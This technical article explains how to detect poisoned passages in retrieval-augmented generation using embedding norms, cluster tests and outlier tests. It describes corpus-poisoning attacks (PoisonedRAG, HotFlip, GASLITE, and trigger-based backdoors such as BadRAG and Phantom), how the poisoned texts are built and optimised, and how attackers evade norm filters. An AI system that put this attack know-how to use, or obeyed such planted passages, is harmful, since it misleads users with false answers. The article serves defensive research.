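# Detecting poisoned passages in retrieval-augmented generation by clustering and outlier tests on embeddings

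## What is a poisoned passage, and what can its embedding show?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a language model uses passages that a search component fetches for each query. Without these passages, the model relies on what it learned in training. That knowledge has a cut-off date and gaps, which the model sometimes fills with fluent but false statements. Fetched passages supply newer or more specialised text, and operators can update the document collection without retraining the model. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all use some form of RAG.

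A poisoned passage is a text that an attacker places in the collection a retrieval-augmented generation system searches, so that the system retrieves it for a chosen question and then gives the attacker's answer. Attackers can often do this because many collections draw on Wikipedia, news sites or the open web, where outsiders can write. Nobody can check millions of passages for truth in advance, so one family of defences uses only each passage's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the text inside the search component. These defences test whether the vector is abnormally long, sits in a suspiciously tight group, or lies far from its neighbours.

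### From a question to an answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the threat with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the false answer "Tim Cook". *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins its description of a defence with the same question and false answer.

Before anyone asks the question, an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector called an embedding, processes every passage in the collection, and the system stores the embeddings in a database. The same encoder, or one trained jointly with it, then embeds the question when it arrives. The retriever scores the stored passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's and keeps the k highest-scoring ones, called the top-k, where k is commonly five. In the formal description in *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), the system then joins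 these passages to the question to make an augmented query, and the language model uses it to write the answer. In a collection with no poisoned passages, the top five would mostly concern OpenAI and its leadership, and the model would name Sam Altman. But the retriever ranks passages by similarity of meaning and doesn't check whether they are true, so a passage saying that Tim Cook runs OpenAI can also rank highly.

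Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, though two are enough to show how the ranking works. Draw the question as an arrow one unit long that points due east, with coordinates (1, 0). One passage has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), an arrow of length 1 that points somewhat north of east. Another has (1.5, 2.0), an arrow of length 2.5 that points further north. The length of an arrow is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, ignores length and gives the shorter passage 0.8 and the longer one 0.6. The dot product multiplies the cosine by both norms:

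q · p = ‖q‖ ‖p‖ cos θ

Under the dot product, the passage with the shorter embedding still scores 0.8, but the one with the longer embedding scores 1.5 and ranks above it. A passage can therefore outrank another because its embedding is longer, even when the embedding's direction fits the question less well.

### The standard attack

Most geometric defences are tested mainly against PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues in which a poisoned passage must meet two conditions. Its embedding must be close enough to the question's embedding for the passage to enter the top-k (the retrieval condition), and its text must lead the model to the false answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but gives the model no answer. Each poisoned passage therefore has two parts, one that gets it retrieved and one that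 contains the false claim.

They tested the attack on three public question sets, each with its own collection, which nearly all later work has reused:

- Natural Questions (NQ), with 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia.
- HotpotQA, with 5,233,329 passages from Wikipedia and questions that often need facts from more than one passage.
- MS MARCO, with 8,841,823 passages from web documents gathered through Microsoft's Bing.

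For each of 100 questions per dataset, the experiment added five poisoned passages, and the retriever returned five passages per question. On NQ, with no attacker access to the retriever, 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer, was 97% with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model. Either part of the poisoned text was less effective alone. Text that met only the retrieval condition made up all of the retrieved passages but produced the false answer for only 3% of the questions. The false claims alone made up about half of the retrieved passages and reached an ASR of 69%. The attack was easier on HotpotQA, where the false claims alone made up 99% of the retrieved passages and the ASR was 100%.

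Five poisoned passages among 2.7 million can make up all the text the model is given to answer a question. A defence at query time is therefore concerned with the poison share, the fraction of retrieved passages that are poisoned. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how often a few poisoned passages become a majority of those retrieved. With three poisoned passages per NQ question and k = 5, at least one reached the top 5 in 94.1% of cases and all three did in 52.9%. Their set-up helps the attacker somewhat, because the poisoned passages are added directly to a pool of fifty candidates and skip the keyword search that selected the others.

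The share also depends on k and on how many clean passages compete for the same places. Five poisoned passages can fill a top-5 but at most half of a top-10. Zou and colleagues found that the ASR fell once k exceeded the number of poisoned passages, since clean ones took the remaining places. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) enlarged the NQ collection with more passages that support the correct answers, and the ASR of the same attack dropped from 62% to 11%. A question is much harder to poison when many clean passages answer it than when only one is relevant.

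An attacker does not always need five poisoned passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack, CorruptRAG, that adds only one poisoned text per question. PoisonedRAG can also succeed with one. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a single PoisonedRAG passage in an undefended system with k = 5 gave an ASR of 73% on NQ for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 39% for GPT-4o. This matters for the discussion of clusters below, because a single poisoned passage has no others to cluster with.

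### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in PoisonedRAG knows the target question and can add a few passages for it, but cannot read the collection, inspect or query the language model, or control what users type. An outsider can add passages by editing Wikipedia pages or publishing a website that the operator's crawler picks up, and an insider can upload files to a company's internal store.

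In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the retriever and must rely on the wording of the question. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can compute embeddings, adjusting the passage's text until its embedding scores well. Zou and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with the example of ChatRTX, an NVIDIA product whose default retriever anyone can download.

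Papers define "black-box" and "white-box" differently. Arzanipour and colleagues let their black-box adversary send queries to the system and read its answers, which Zou and colleagues rule out. Arzanipour's white-box adversary can also see the stored embeddings and the language model's parameters. Zhou and colleagues allow access to the collection, the retriever and the weights of open models. Separately from this access, an attacker may know the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. A filter that stops PoisonedRAG in its published form may still fail against an adaptive attack.

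White-box access helps an attacker more when retrieval ranks passages by dot product than by cosine similarity. An attacker can raise the dot product by changing an embedding's length as well as its direction, whereas cosine similarity depends only on direction. Zhang and colleagues found dot-product retrieval particularly vulnerable, and they attribute this to the larger space in which an attacker can optimise. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern only for white-box attacks. When they replaced the dot product with cosine similarity on MS MARCO, the white-box attacker's share of the retrieved passages fell from 94% to 76%, while the black-box attacker's share rose slightly, from 89% to 93%.

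### Three signals in the geometry

Tests on the text itself have had little success against this attack. Zou and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, expecting poisoned passages to read oddly. The scores of poisoned and clean passages overlapped so much that catching most of the poisoned ones meant flagging a large fraction of the clean ones. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar overlap. Deleting exact duplicates left the attack success rate unchanged on all three question sets, because the poisoned passages for each question differ in wording.

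A geometric filter checks for three kinds of anomaly, which can be shown in the two-dimensional picture of embeddings as arrows. The first is an abnormal norm, where an arrow is far longer or shorter than is normal for the collection. This may be a by-product of optimising a text for a dot-product ranking. The second is a tight cluster, where several arrows end at almost the same point. This can happen when a set of passages must all resemble one question and support one claim. The third is an outlier, an arrow that points away from the rest.

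These signals can contradict each other. If four of five retrieved passages are poisoned and lie close together, the outlier is the one clean passage, and a filter that removes outliers leaves only poison. Li and colleagues call coordinated poison a "dense inlier" because it sits in the dense part of the retrieved set, where outlier tests do not flag it. A cluster filter would remove the four poisoned passages, while a majority filter would keep them. Which filter helps depends on the share of passages that are poisoned, which the operator does not know. Clusters also form without poisoning, since clean passages about the same person or event will lie close together.

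The choice of vectors also matters. Li and colleagues' CoordGuard filter and the filter that Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose in *GuardRAG* both scale every embedding to length one before comparing passages, which removes any information the norms might have carried.

### Where the filter sits, and what it costs

A filter can scan the stored collection before any question arrives, or check the retrieved passages just before they reach the model. A scan of the collection runs offline and can use a great many honest passages for comparison, but it needs access to the whole store, and the defender does not know which questions the attacker is targeting. A filter on the retrieved set can use the question and does not need access to the store, which suits an operator who searches someone else's collection. Poisoned passages are also most concentrated in the retrieved set. However, the sample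 is tiny, so with k = 5 the filter must judge whether an arrangement is normal from only five points. GuardRAG reduces this problem by retrieving ten passages instead of five.

In either placement, a typical geometric filter is appealing because it needs no training on examples of attacks and no extra calls to the language model. Defences such as RobustRAG instead have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. Zhou and colleagues counted eleven model calls per query for RobustRAG and a running time on NQ almost twelve times that of undefended RAG. TrustRAG's clustering stage needed no call beyond the usual one and took 1.4 times as long as the undefended system. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) report in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* that their filter, RAGDefender, runs without a graphics processor and averages 0.77 seconds per iteration, against 9.55 for RobustRAG.

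The geometric calculation is fast, but computing the embeddings can take longer. CoordGuard's calculation takes about 1.3 milliseconds per query on real passages. The full check takes about 33 milliseconds, because CoordGuard uses a different encoder from the retriever's and has to encode the question and the five passages again. An operator with a fixed collection can compute the second set of passage embeddings in advance. A separate encoder also lets a geometric filter check the results of a keyword search that uses no embeddings.

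### Four numbers, and why one is not enough

Jiao and colleagues report all four quantities needed to judge such a filter. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions for which the system's answer contains the attacker's answer as a string of text. Answer accuracy is the share for which it contains the correct answer. The poison removal rate is the fraction of retrieved poisoned passages that the filter deletes, and the honest removal rate is the fraction of retrieved honest passages that it deletes. Zhou and colleagues report the clean retention rate, which is the fraction of retrieved honest passages that the filter keeps, so a retention rate of 92% is an honest removal rate of 8%.

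String matching is crude because an answer that mentions both Tim Cook and Sam Altman counts as a success for the attacker and as a correct answer. For one attack on NQ, Jiao and colleagues report an accuracy of 99% and an ASR of 13% for GPT-5, so at least 12% of its answers must have contained both strings. Zou and colleagues checked their string matches by hand and found modest differences. For GPT-4 on NQ, for instance, the ASR was 97% by matching and 92% by human judgement.

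Attack success rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable, partly because the researchers count different questions and judge answers differently. Jiao and colleagues count every attacked question, whereas Li and colleagues count only those for which a poisoned passage reached the top-k results. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers.

A low ASR also does not prove that a filter detects anything. Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions, and the retriever returns ten passages for each, five poisoned and five clean. Suppose also that the model can answer 70 of the questions correctly from memory and would never produce the attacker's answers on its own.

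| Filter | Poison removed | Honest passages removed | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 490 of 500 (98%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 2% | 85% |
| Deletes everything | 500 of 500 (100%) | 500 of 500 (100%) | 0% | 70% |

A filter that deletes every passage scores best on attack success rate (ASR) and poison removal, and its accuracy looks respectable. Only the share of honest passages removed reveals the problem. The filter leaves a bare language model, which is no use for the questions the RAG system was built to answer.

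In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of the NQ questions correctly with no retrieval and 71% with clean retrieval. With five poisoned passages injected and the top five passages retrieved, the clustering stage of TrustRAG cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 6%, and accuracy was 67%. Hardly any honest passages were retrieved, so most of the correct answers must have come from the model's memory. The clustering stage worked, but a rule that deleted every passage would have scored about as well. HotpotQA better distinguishes selective filtering from deleting everything, because the same model answered only 38% of its questions correctly from memory and 71% with clean retrieval.

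To control for this problem, Li and colleagues compared filters that delete the same number of passages and differ only in how they choose them. Without a filter, the attack success rate (ASR) on questions where poison had reached the top 5 was 57.6%. Deleting passages at random lowered it to 48%, and deleting the least relevant ones left it at 57%. Deleting a tight group close to the question lowered it to between 13% and 18%, depending on how they picked the group. On the subset of questions that the model could not answer from memory, CoordGuard, set to delete a group whenever it found one, held the ASR to 13.8%.

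## Can the length of a vector give a poisoned passage away?

The length of an embedding can expose a poisoned passage if the retriever ranks by dot product and the attacker has optimised the passage for that ranking. If the question embedding has length 1, the dot product is the length of the passage embedding times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings.

A clean passage with norm 1 and cosine 0.8 scores 0.8. A poisoned passage with a cosine of only 0.5 scores 1.0 if its norm is 2, so it ranks higher. If the system scales that vector down to norm 1 before ranking, the poisoned passage scores 0.5 and ranks below the clean one. A defender can therefore delete passages with abnormally long vectors, or keep every passage and cap the vector lengths.

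Attackers with white-box access usually improve a text by following the gradient of its score, which gives the direction of change in the embedding that raises the score fastest. For the dot product, the gradient with respect to the passage embedding p is simply the question vector q. Part of q lies along p whenever the angle between them is under 90 degrees, so lengthening p helps. For cosine similarity the gradient is

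(q − cos θ · p/‖p‖) / ‖p‖

which is at right angles to p. It rewards turning the vector but never lengthening it. In either case the attacker can change only words, so the vector grows only if some string of words makes the encoder produce a long one.

### Norm clipping

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, found very long vectors among passages they had optimised to be retrieved for as many questions as possible. They grouped a set of training questions and wrote one passage of 50 tokens (words or word fragments) for each group. They started from a random passage and ran 5,000 steps of HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose word substitutions. At each step they picked one position, shortlisted 100 replacement tokens and kept the one that most raised the average score. The results are strings of mostly unrelated words.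 The passage for a group of basketball questions contains "rookie" and "bulls" along with "harta" and "bracelet".

A single such passage entered Contriever's top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen Natural Questions (NQ) queries, and fifty passages raised this to 99.4%. Contriever is an open retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. These figures measure only retrieval, since no language model answered the questions.

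An attack this broad needs a long vector because one vector cannot point toward many different questions at once. Suppose two question vectors of length 1 are at right angles. A passage vector halfway between them has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so at length 1 it ranks below a clean passage of the same length with a cosine of 0.8. At length 1.2 it scores 0.85 and ranks above such a passage on both questions. Zhong and colleagues argue more generally that the attacker cannot bring the angle to zero for a wide set of questions and should therefore concentrate on the length.

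Their defence caps the norm of every passage in the collection at a constant α:

clipped p = p · min(‖p‖, α) / ‖p‖

The formula printed in their paper has the fraction upside down, which would lengthen long vectors, but the description and results fit the version given here. They measured the effect for Contriever on NQ, with these results:

| Cap on the norm (α) | Questions with a poisoned passage in the top 20 | Top-20 retrieval accuracy, no attack |
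|---|---|---|
| No cap | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Close to 0 (equivalent to cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

At α = 1.75 the attack almost disappears, and accuracy falls by 3.3 percentage points. Even at the loosest cap, 2.25, accuracy falls by more than four points. Shortening the vectors of irrelevant passages could not have caused that loss, so some passages that answer questions must have norms above 2.25. A filter that deleted every passage with a norm above 2.25 would delete them too, whereas clipping only lowers their rank.

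Zhong and colleagues warn that norms may not reveal attacks on a narrower set of questions, or on retrievers such as ColBERT, which represents each text by several vectors. Their test of the cap is also limited, because they optimised the poisoned passages for the ordinary dot product and applied the cap afterwards. An attacker who knew about the cap would optimise the clipped score instead, by adjusting the direction of the passages' vectors.

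### The gap depends on the retriever

The norm gap is much smaller for some retrievers than for Contriever. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the attack and largely confirmed the original results. They also tried a version in which the attacker knows no questions and instead optimises each poisoned passage to resemble the average of a group of stored passages. When they tested this version on ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 arguments, the poisoned passages had a norm of 8.51 with Contriever, against 1.69 for the ordinary ones. With Dragon+, a newer retriever that also ranks by dot product, the norms were 70.87 and 65.65.

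Poisoned vectors are about five times as long as ordinary ones for Contriever but only 8% longer for Dragon+. The attack was also more successful against Contriever. When poison made up 0.01% of the collection (about one passage for ArguAna), it reached the top 20 results for over 80% of questions with Contriever. It had little effect on Dragon+, even when it made up a larger share. The study calls the link between vector length and robustness intuitive and leaves a proper test to future work.

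A small gap does not mean there is nothing to detect. In the same study, HotFlip still worked against Dragon+ when the attacker had a set of training questions, and the norm measurements do not cover the passages from that attack. The cut-off also has to be set separately for each encoder, since a cap of 1.75 makes sense for Contriever but would shorten practically every Dragon+ vector.

Long vectors are also specific to the encoder the attacker optimised against. When the researchers generated passages against one retriever and ranked them with another, the success rate was zero in most pairings. An attacker who doesn't know which retriever the system uses would gain little from this optimisation and would probably write a passage in plain language instead.

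### A stronger attack and a norm filter

HotFlip is a fairly weak optimiser, so the norms of its passages may not show what a better attacker would produce. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) presents a stronger attack, GASLITE, which keeps a malicious statement fixed at the start of the passage and optimises 100 tokens after it. GASLITE changes several tokens in each round. It rejects any sequence that would change when written out as text and split into tokens again, because attackers can insert only text into a collection.

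The GASLITE study tested nine retrievers, five that rank by cosine similarity and four by dot product, and found the dot-product models more vulnerable. On these models, GASLITE's passages had larger norms than honest ones, and the attack succeeded more often on the models where the norms were larger. A larger norm can raise a dot-product score considerably. When the attacker targeted one known question on Contriever, a dot-product model, padding the malicious statement with the question gave an average score of 1.41, while GASLITE reached 3.45. On E5, which uses cosine similarity and so can't score any passage above 1, the averages were 0.88 and 0.97.

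Some dot-product models allow less growth. On ANCE, the malicious statement alone scored 698 and the optimised passage scored 719. Even if the whole gain had come from length, the vector would be only 3% longer. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why only some models produce long vectors.

They also tested a norm filter on a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. The attacker wanted ten passages to appear for any question about a chosen concept, such as Harry Potter, and had seen only half of the questions. The filter deleted every passage whose vector was longer than that of any honest passage, so it removed no honest ones. It caught GASLITE's passages. They then adapted the attack to penalise long vectors during optimisation. After filtering, the adapted attack still put a poisoned passage in the top 10 for 9.6% of the unseen questions, while simpler attacks achieved about 0%.

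For an attacker with this goal, 9.6% is a poor result, because the Contriever models were among the easiest targets without a filter. The norm limit makes broad attacks on a dot-product retriever much harder but does not rule them out. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that further work could give attackers a better trade-off between norm and success.

### When the norm carries no signal

Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes length as a signal. If the system keeps the original lengths but ranks by cosine, a defender can still measure them, but the attacker has no reason to increase them. Neither arrangement stops poisoning. GASLITE took first place for all 50 single questions tested on each of nine retrievers, including the five that use cosine. Among the cosine models, E5, which places even unrelated texts fairly close together, was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, which spreads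 them out.

The signal is also likely to be missing when the attacker didn't optimise the text token by token. Black-box PoisonedRAG, for example, puts the target question in front of a fluent false passage, and nothing about this pushes the norm upward. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-question test on Contriever, adding the question to the malicious passage put it in the top 10 for 96% of questions.

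Norm tests therefore work best on passages that a defender could often also recognise from the text. Scoring passages by their probability under GPT-2, an early language model, separated Zhong and colleagues' strings of words from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly. The same kind of test failed on the fluent passages of PoisonedRAG.

### Thirteen attacks and one norm test

Zhang and colleagues included norm-based detection in RAG Security Bench, their comparison of poisoning attacks and defences. The test computes each passage's norm with the retriever's own encoder and flags those above a threshold. They ran it against thirteen attacks, with Contriever as the retriever and GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. Seven attacks aim at a chosen false answer. The other six try to make the system refuse to answer, three of them only when the question contains a particular trigger phrase. For those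 six, the attack success rate (ASR) counts refusals. The results on NQ were:

| Attack | Intended result | ASR, no defence | ASR, norm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False answer | 62% | 61% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | False answer | 64% | 64% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | False answer | 94% | 94% |
| Prompt injection, white-box | False answer | 97% | 97% |
| AGGD | False answer | 51% | 50% |
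| CorruptRAG-AS | False answer | 89% | 90% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | 88% | 89% |
| Jamming by instruction | Refusal | 85% | 85% |
| Jamming by model-written text | Refusal | 87% | 87% |
| Jamming by optimisation | Refusal | 59% | 63% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on trigger | 99% | 100% |
| BadRAG | Refusal on trigger | 35% | 36% |
| Phantom | Refusal on trigger | 0% | 3% |

The norm test lowered no attack's ASR by more than one percentage point. TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved passages, held every ASR to 6% or less but often removed honest passages too. The norm test did little better on other question sets. One of its larger effects was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it cut the ASR of AGGD from 68% to 60%, but accuracy also fell, from 21% to 19%.

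The benchmark's default settings explain much of this failure. The retriever ranked passages by cosine similarity, so long vectors gave the attacker no advantage. Seven of the thirteen attacks also do not use the retriever's parameters, so they could not have optimised an embedding. The table is good evidence that a norm test does not protect a cosine-ranked system from these attacks, but much weaker evidence about dot-product retrieval.

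BadRAG and Phantom both use white-box access to optimise their passages, and both did badly under cosine ranking. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product, BadRAG's ASR on NQ rose from 35% to 81% and Phantom's from 0% to 97%. A norm test would have its best chance against attacks like these, which need the dot product to succeed, but the figures in the table come from cosine ranking.

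Zhang and colleagues attribute the test's weakness to the variety of the collection, where passages come from many sources and their norms follow different distributions. A threshold that suits one kind of text is therefore too strict or too loose for another. A low threshold removes clean passages with long vectors, as the accuracy losses from clipping suggest, and a high one misses most poisoned passages.

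Setting the threshold at the longest honest vector, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did, avoids deleting honest passages, but it lets a single unusual text set the limit for a collection of 8.8 million passages. The operator must also know that this text is honest, because a poisoned passage already in the collection could raise the limit. An attacker who has the encoder can also measure a vector's length before submitting the passage, and rewrite the passage if the vector is suspiciously long.

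## Why do poisoned passages for one question lie close together?

Poisoned passages for one question can lie close together for two reasons. They must all resemble the question, or the retriever will not pick them. They also tend to share an origin, because they assert the same false answer and one language model has often written them all from one prompt. Neither reason depends on vector length, so the passages can cluster even when a norm test does not flag them. The second reason is more useful to a defender, because relevant unpoisoned passages also resemble the question but less often share an origin.

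### Closeness to the question

In the two-dimensional picture, suppose the question is at (1, 0) and two poisoned passages have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the question, but they lie on opposite sides of it, so their cosine with each other is only 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28.

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Take two passage vectors of length 1 that each have a cosine of at least c with the question, where c is not negative. Each lies within an angle of arccos c of the question, so the angle between the two passages is at most 2 arccos c. The cosine falls as an angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, which gives

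cosine between the passages ≥ cos(2 arccos c) = 2c² − 1

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) derives the general version, in which the two passages may have different cosine similarities to the question, and shows that the bound is tight.

The bound describes the worst case. For a more typical figure, split each passage vector into a part that points along the question and a remainder at right angles to it. If both passages have a cosine of exactly c with the question, their cosine with each other is

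c² + (1 − c²) r

where r is the cosine between the two remainders. The worst case is r = −1, where the remainders point in opposite directions. In hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually close to right angles, so two passages that share nothing except their resemblance to the question should have r near 0 and a cosine near c². A common origin raises r.

| Cosine of each passage with the question (c) | Lowest possible cosine between them (2c² − 1) | Cosine if they share nothing else (c²) |
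|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 |

Closeness to the question therefore forces passages to cluster only when it is extreme. At c = 0.7, the two passages can be slightly more than a right angle apart. Some attacks get extremely close. Two passages at GASLITE's average of 0.97 on E5 must have a cosine of at least 0.88 with each other. This is less remarkable on E5 than it would be on most encoders, because E5 also places unrelated texts close together.

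### A common origin

Zhou and colleagues use both causes to explain why TrustRAG can look for clusters. PoisonedRAG generates several false passages for a question by running a language model at different temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). The passages are similar from the start because the same process produces them. Zhou and colleagues argue that optimising the passages towards the question then brings them even closer together.

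*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a defence that compares rankings, attributes the clusters solely to the passages' closeness to the question. In this account, attackers move the embeddings of otherwise irrelevant passages towards the question but keep the changes small to avoid detection. The passages approach the question "along similar trajectories" and end up in a tight cluster. This explanation seems incomplete, because passages that started far apart and changed only a little would still be far apart. Their paths can be similar only if they start near each other, which a common origin would explain.

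Research unrelated to poisoning also suggests that a common origin produces similar embeddings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 to allow varied output. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt still had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same prompt averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Poisoned passages could therefore lie close together even if several models wrote them.

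In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models in the original project and found that much of this similarity comes from the prompt. Answers to different prompts had a median cosine of about 0.11, and it made almost no difference whether the same model had written both. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. The prompt does not explain all of the similarity, because same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

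If poisoned passages resemble the text in the two studies, much of their closeness comes from sharing a topic, and the shared false claim adds more. The topic does not help a defender much, because honest passages retrieved for the same question share it too. The comparison is loose because both studies measured model-written text and have no human baseline.

### What the measurements show

Zhou and colleagues plotted the retrieved passages for a sample question from Natural Questions (NQ), with one to five poisoned passages. A single poisoned passage lay among the clean ones, but when there were more than two, the poisoned passages tended to form a distinct group. These plots are only an illustration because they cover one question. Zhou and colleagues say that their experiments leave out the question that black-box PoisonedRAG puts in front of each false passage. If the plots also leave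 it out, the group formed without the text that pulls passages towards the question, which suggests that the poisoned passages lie close together because they have a common origin.

They also compared the wording of passages with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Groups of poisoned passages scored higher than pairs of one poisoned and one clean passage. This is further evidence of a common origin, and it does not depend on any encoder.

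Gao and colleagues looked for closeness in the retrievers' own rankings. For each question, they selected the 20 most relevant honest passages and added five poisoned ones. They then used each retrieved passage as a query. Poisoned passages ranked near the top when the query was another poisoned passage, but were spread more evenly through the ranking when the query was an honest one. The ranking for a poisoned passage also resembled the ranking for the original question, as expected if the passage and the question lie close together. The experiment therefore supports both causes but does not separate their effects.

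The largest count comes from Jiao and colleagues, who examined 100 questions from each of three question sets under each of three attacks, for 900 cases in all. The attacks were the black-box and white-box versions of PoisonedRAG, and POISONCRAFT, which builds each passage from a fixed template, keywords that suit the retriever and an optimised 20-token ending. In 896 cases, the poisoned passages were closer to each other on average than to the honest ones. In 862 cases, all the retrieved poisoned passages fell into a single cluster.

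Jiao and colleagues measured the straight-line distance d between embeddings of length 1, so a smaller number means a closer pair. The corresponding cosine is 1 − d²/2. Their average distances were:

| Attack | Question set | Poisoned to poisoned | Poisoned to honest | Honest to honest | All poison in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | NQ | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 100% |
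| PoisonedRAG, black-box | HotpotQA | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 100% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | MS MARCO | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 90% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | NQ | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 96% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 94% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | MS MARCO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 82% |
| POISONCRAFT | NQ | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 100% |
| POISONCRAFT | HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 100% |
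| POISONCRAFT | MS MARCO | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 100% |

For black-box PoisonedRAG on NQ, the average distance between poisoned passages corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.93, compared with 0.77 between honest ones. Jiao and colleagues do not report how close the poisoned passages were to the question. If each had a cosine of 0.8 with the question, that alone would give a cosine of about 0.64 between them. To reach 0.93, the parts of their embeddings orthogonal to the question embedding would need a cosine of about 0.8 with each other, so the passages would have to share a good deal besides the question. POISONCRAFT produced the tightest groups, as expected from passages built on a fixed template.

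The count of 896 is weaker evidence than it appears, because honest passages on NQ and HotpotQA were also closer on average to each other than to the poisoned ones, so they would pass the same kind of test. The more useful finding is that poisoned passages were much closer to each other than honest passages were to each other. The count of 862 does not show whether honest passages fell into the same cluster as the poisoned ones. None of the three attacks was designed to avoid forming a cluster, so neither count covers an attacker who tries to spread the passages out.

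### Honest passages near the question

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* that relevant clean passages also lie near the question, so a classifier that relies only on embeddings risks confusing them with poisoned ones. They illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional plot of 100 questions and their most relevant clean and poisoned passages. Their defence, GMTP, examines the words of a passage instead, and looks for influential ones to which a language model assigns low probability in context.

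The 2c² − 1 bound supports their objection because it applies to any two passages. If a poisoned passage and an honest one each have a cosine of 0.9 with the question, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. On MS MARCO, poisoned passages from both versions of PoisonedRAG were closer on average to honest passages than honest passages were to each other.

The objection most weakens a test that measures only each passage's distance from the question. A cluster filter also measures the distances between passages, which can reveal a common origin. The plot by Kim and colleagues does not show whether this extra information is enough. It combines 100 questions and shows the embeddings in only two dimensions, so tight groups within a single question could be hard to see.

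But clean passages can also share an origin. Jiao and colleagues describe a case where the question was "What county is Macungie, PA in?" Five of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned and named Montgomery County, while four clean ones supported the correct answer, Lehigh County. All nine fell into one cluster, which the filter deleted, leaving only a page of apartment listings.

The closest pair in this case was two honest passages that both describe Macungie, in almost the same words, as the second oldest borough in Lehigh County and a suburb of Allentown. They were 0.31 apart, while the closest poisoned pair was 0.35 apart. The wording suggests that the honest passages share a source, as often happens when websites copy from Wikipedia. A case like this would still count towards the 862, because all the poisoned passages are in one cluster.

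### The choice of encoder

The distances also depend on which encoder the defender uses. Gao and colleagues used the retrievers' own embeddings, which an attacker's optimisation targets, while Jiao and colleagues used BGE, a general-purpose encoder that was not part of the retriever.

In BGE's embeddings, the white-box PoisonedRAG passages were further apart than the black-box ones on all three question sets. The white-box attack swaps tokens to raise each passage's score against the question, but this optimisation is specific to the retriever's encoder. A different encoder may treat the swapped tokens as unrelated words, which would push the passages apart. Jiao and colleagues do not report the same distances in the retriever's embeddings, so their results do not test Zhou and colleagues' claim that optimisation tightens the group there.

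An independent encoder therefore probably misses some of the closeness that optimisation creates, but still captures the shared claim and wording. That makes it better suited to detecting a common origin than to detecting optimisation. As with norms, the cut-off has to suit the encoder. In BGE's embeddings, two unpoisoned passages retrieved for the same NQ question typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.77, so a cut-off of 0.8 would flag many ordinary pairs.

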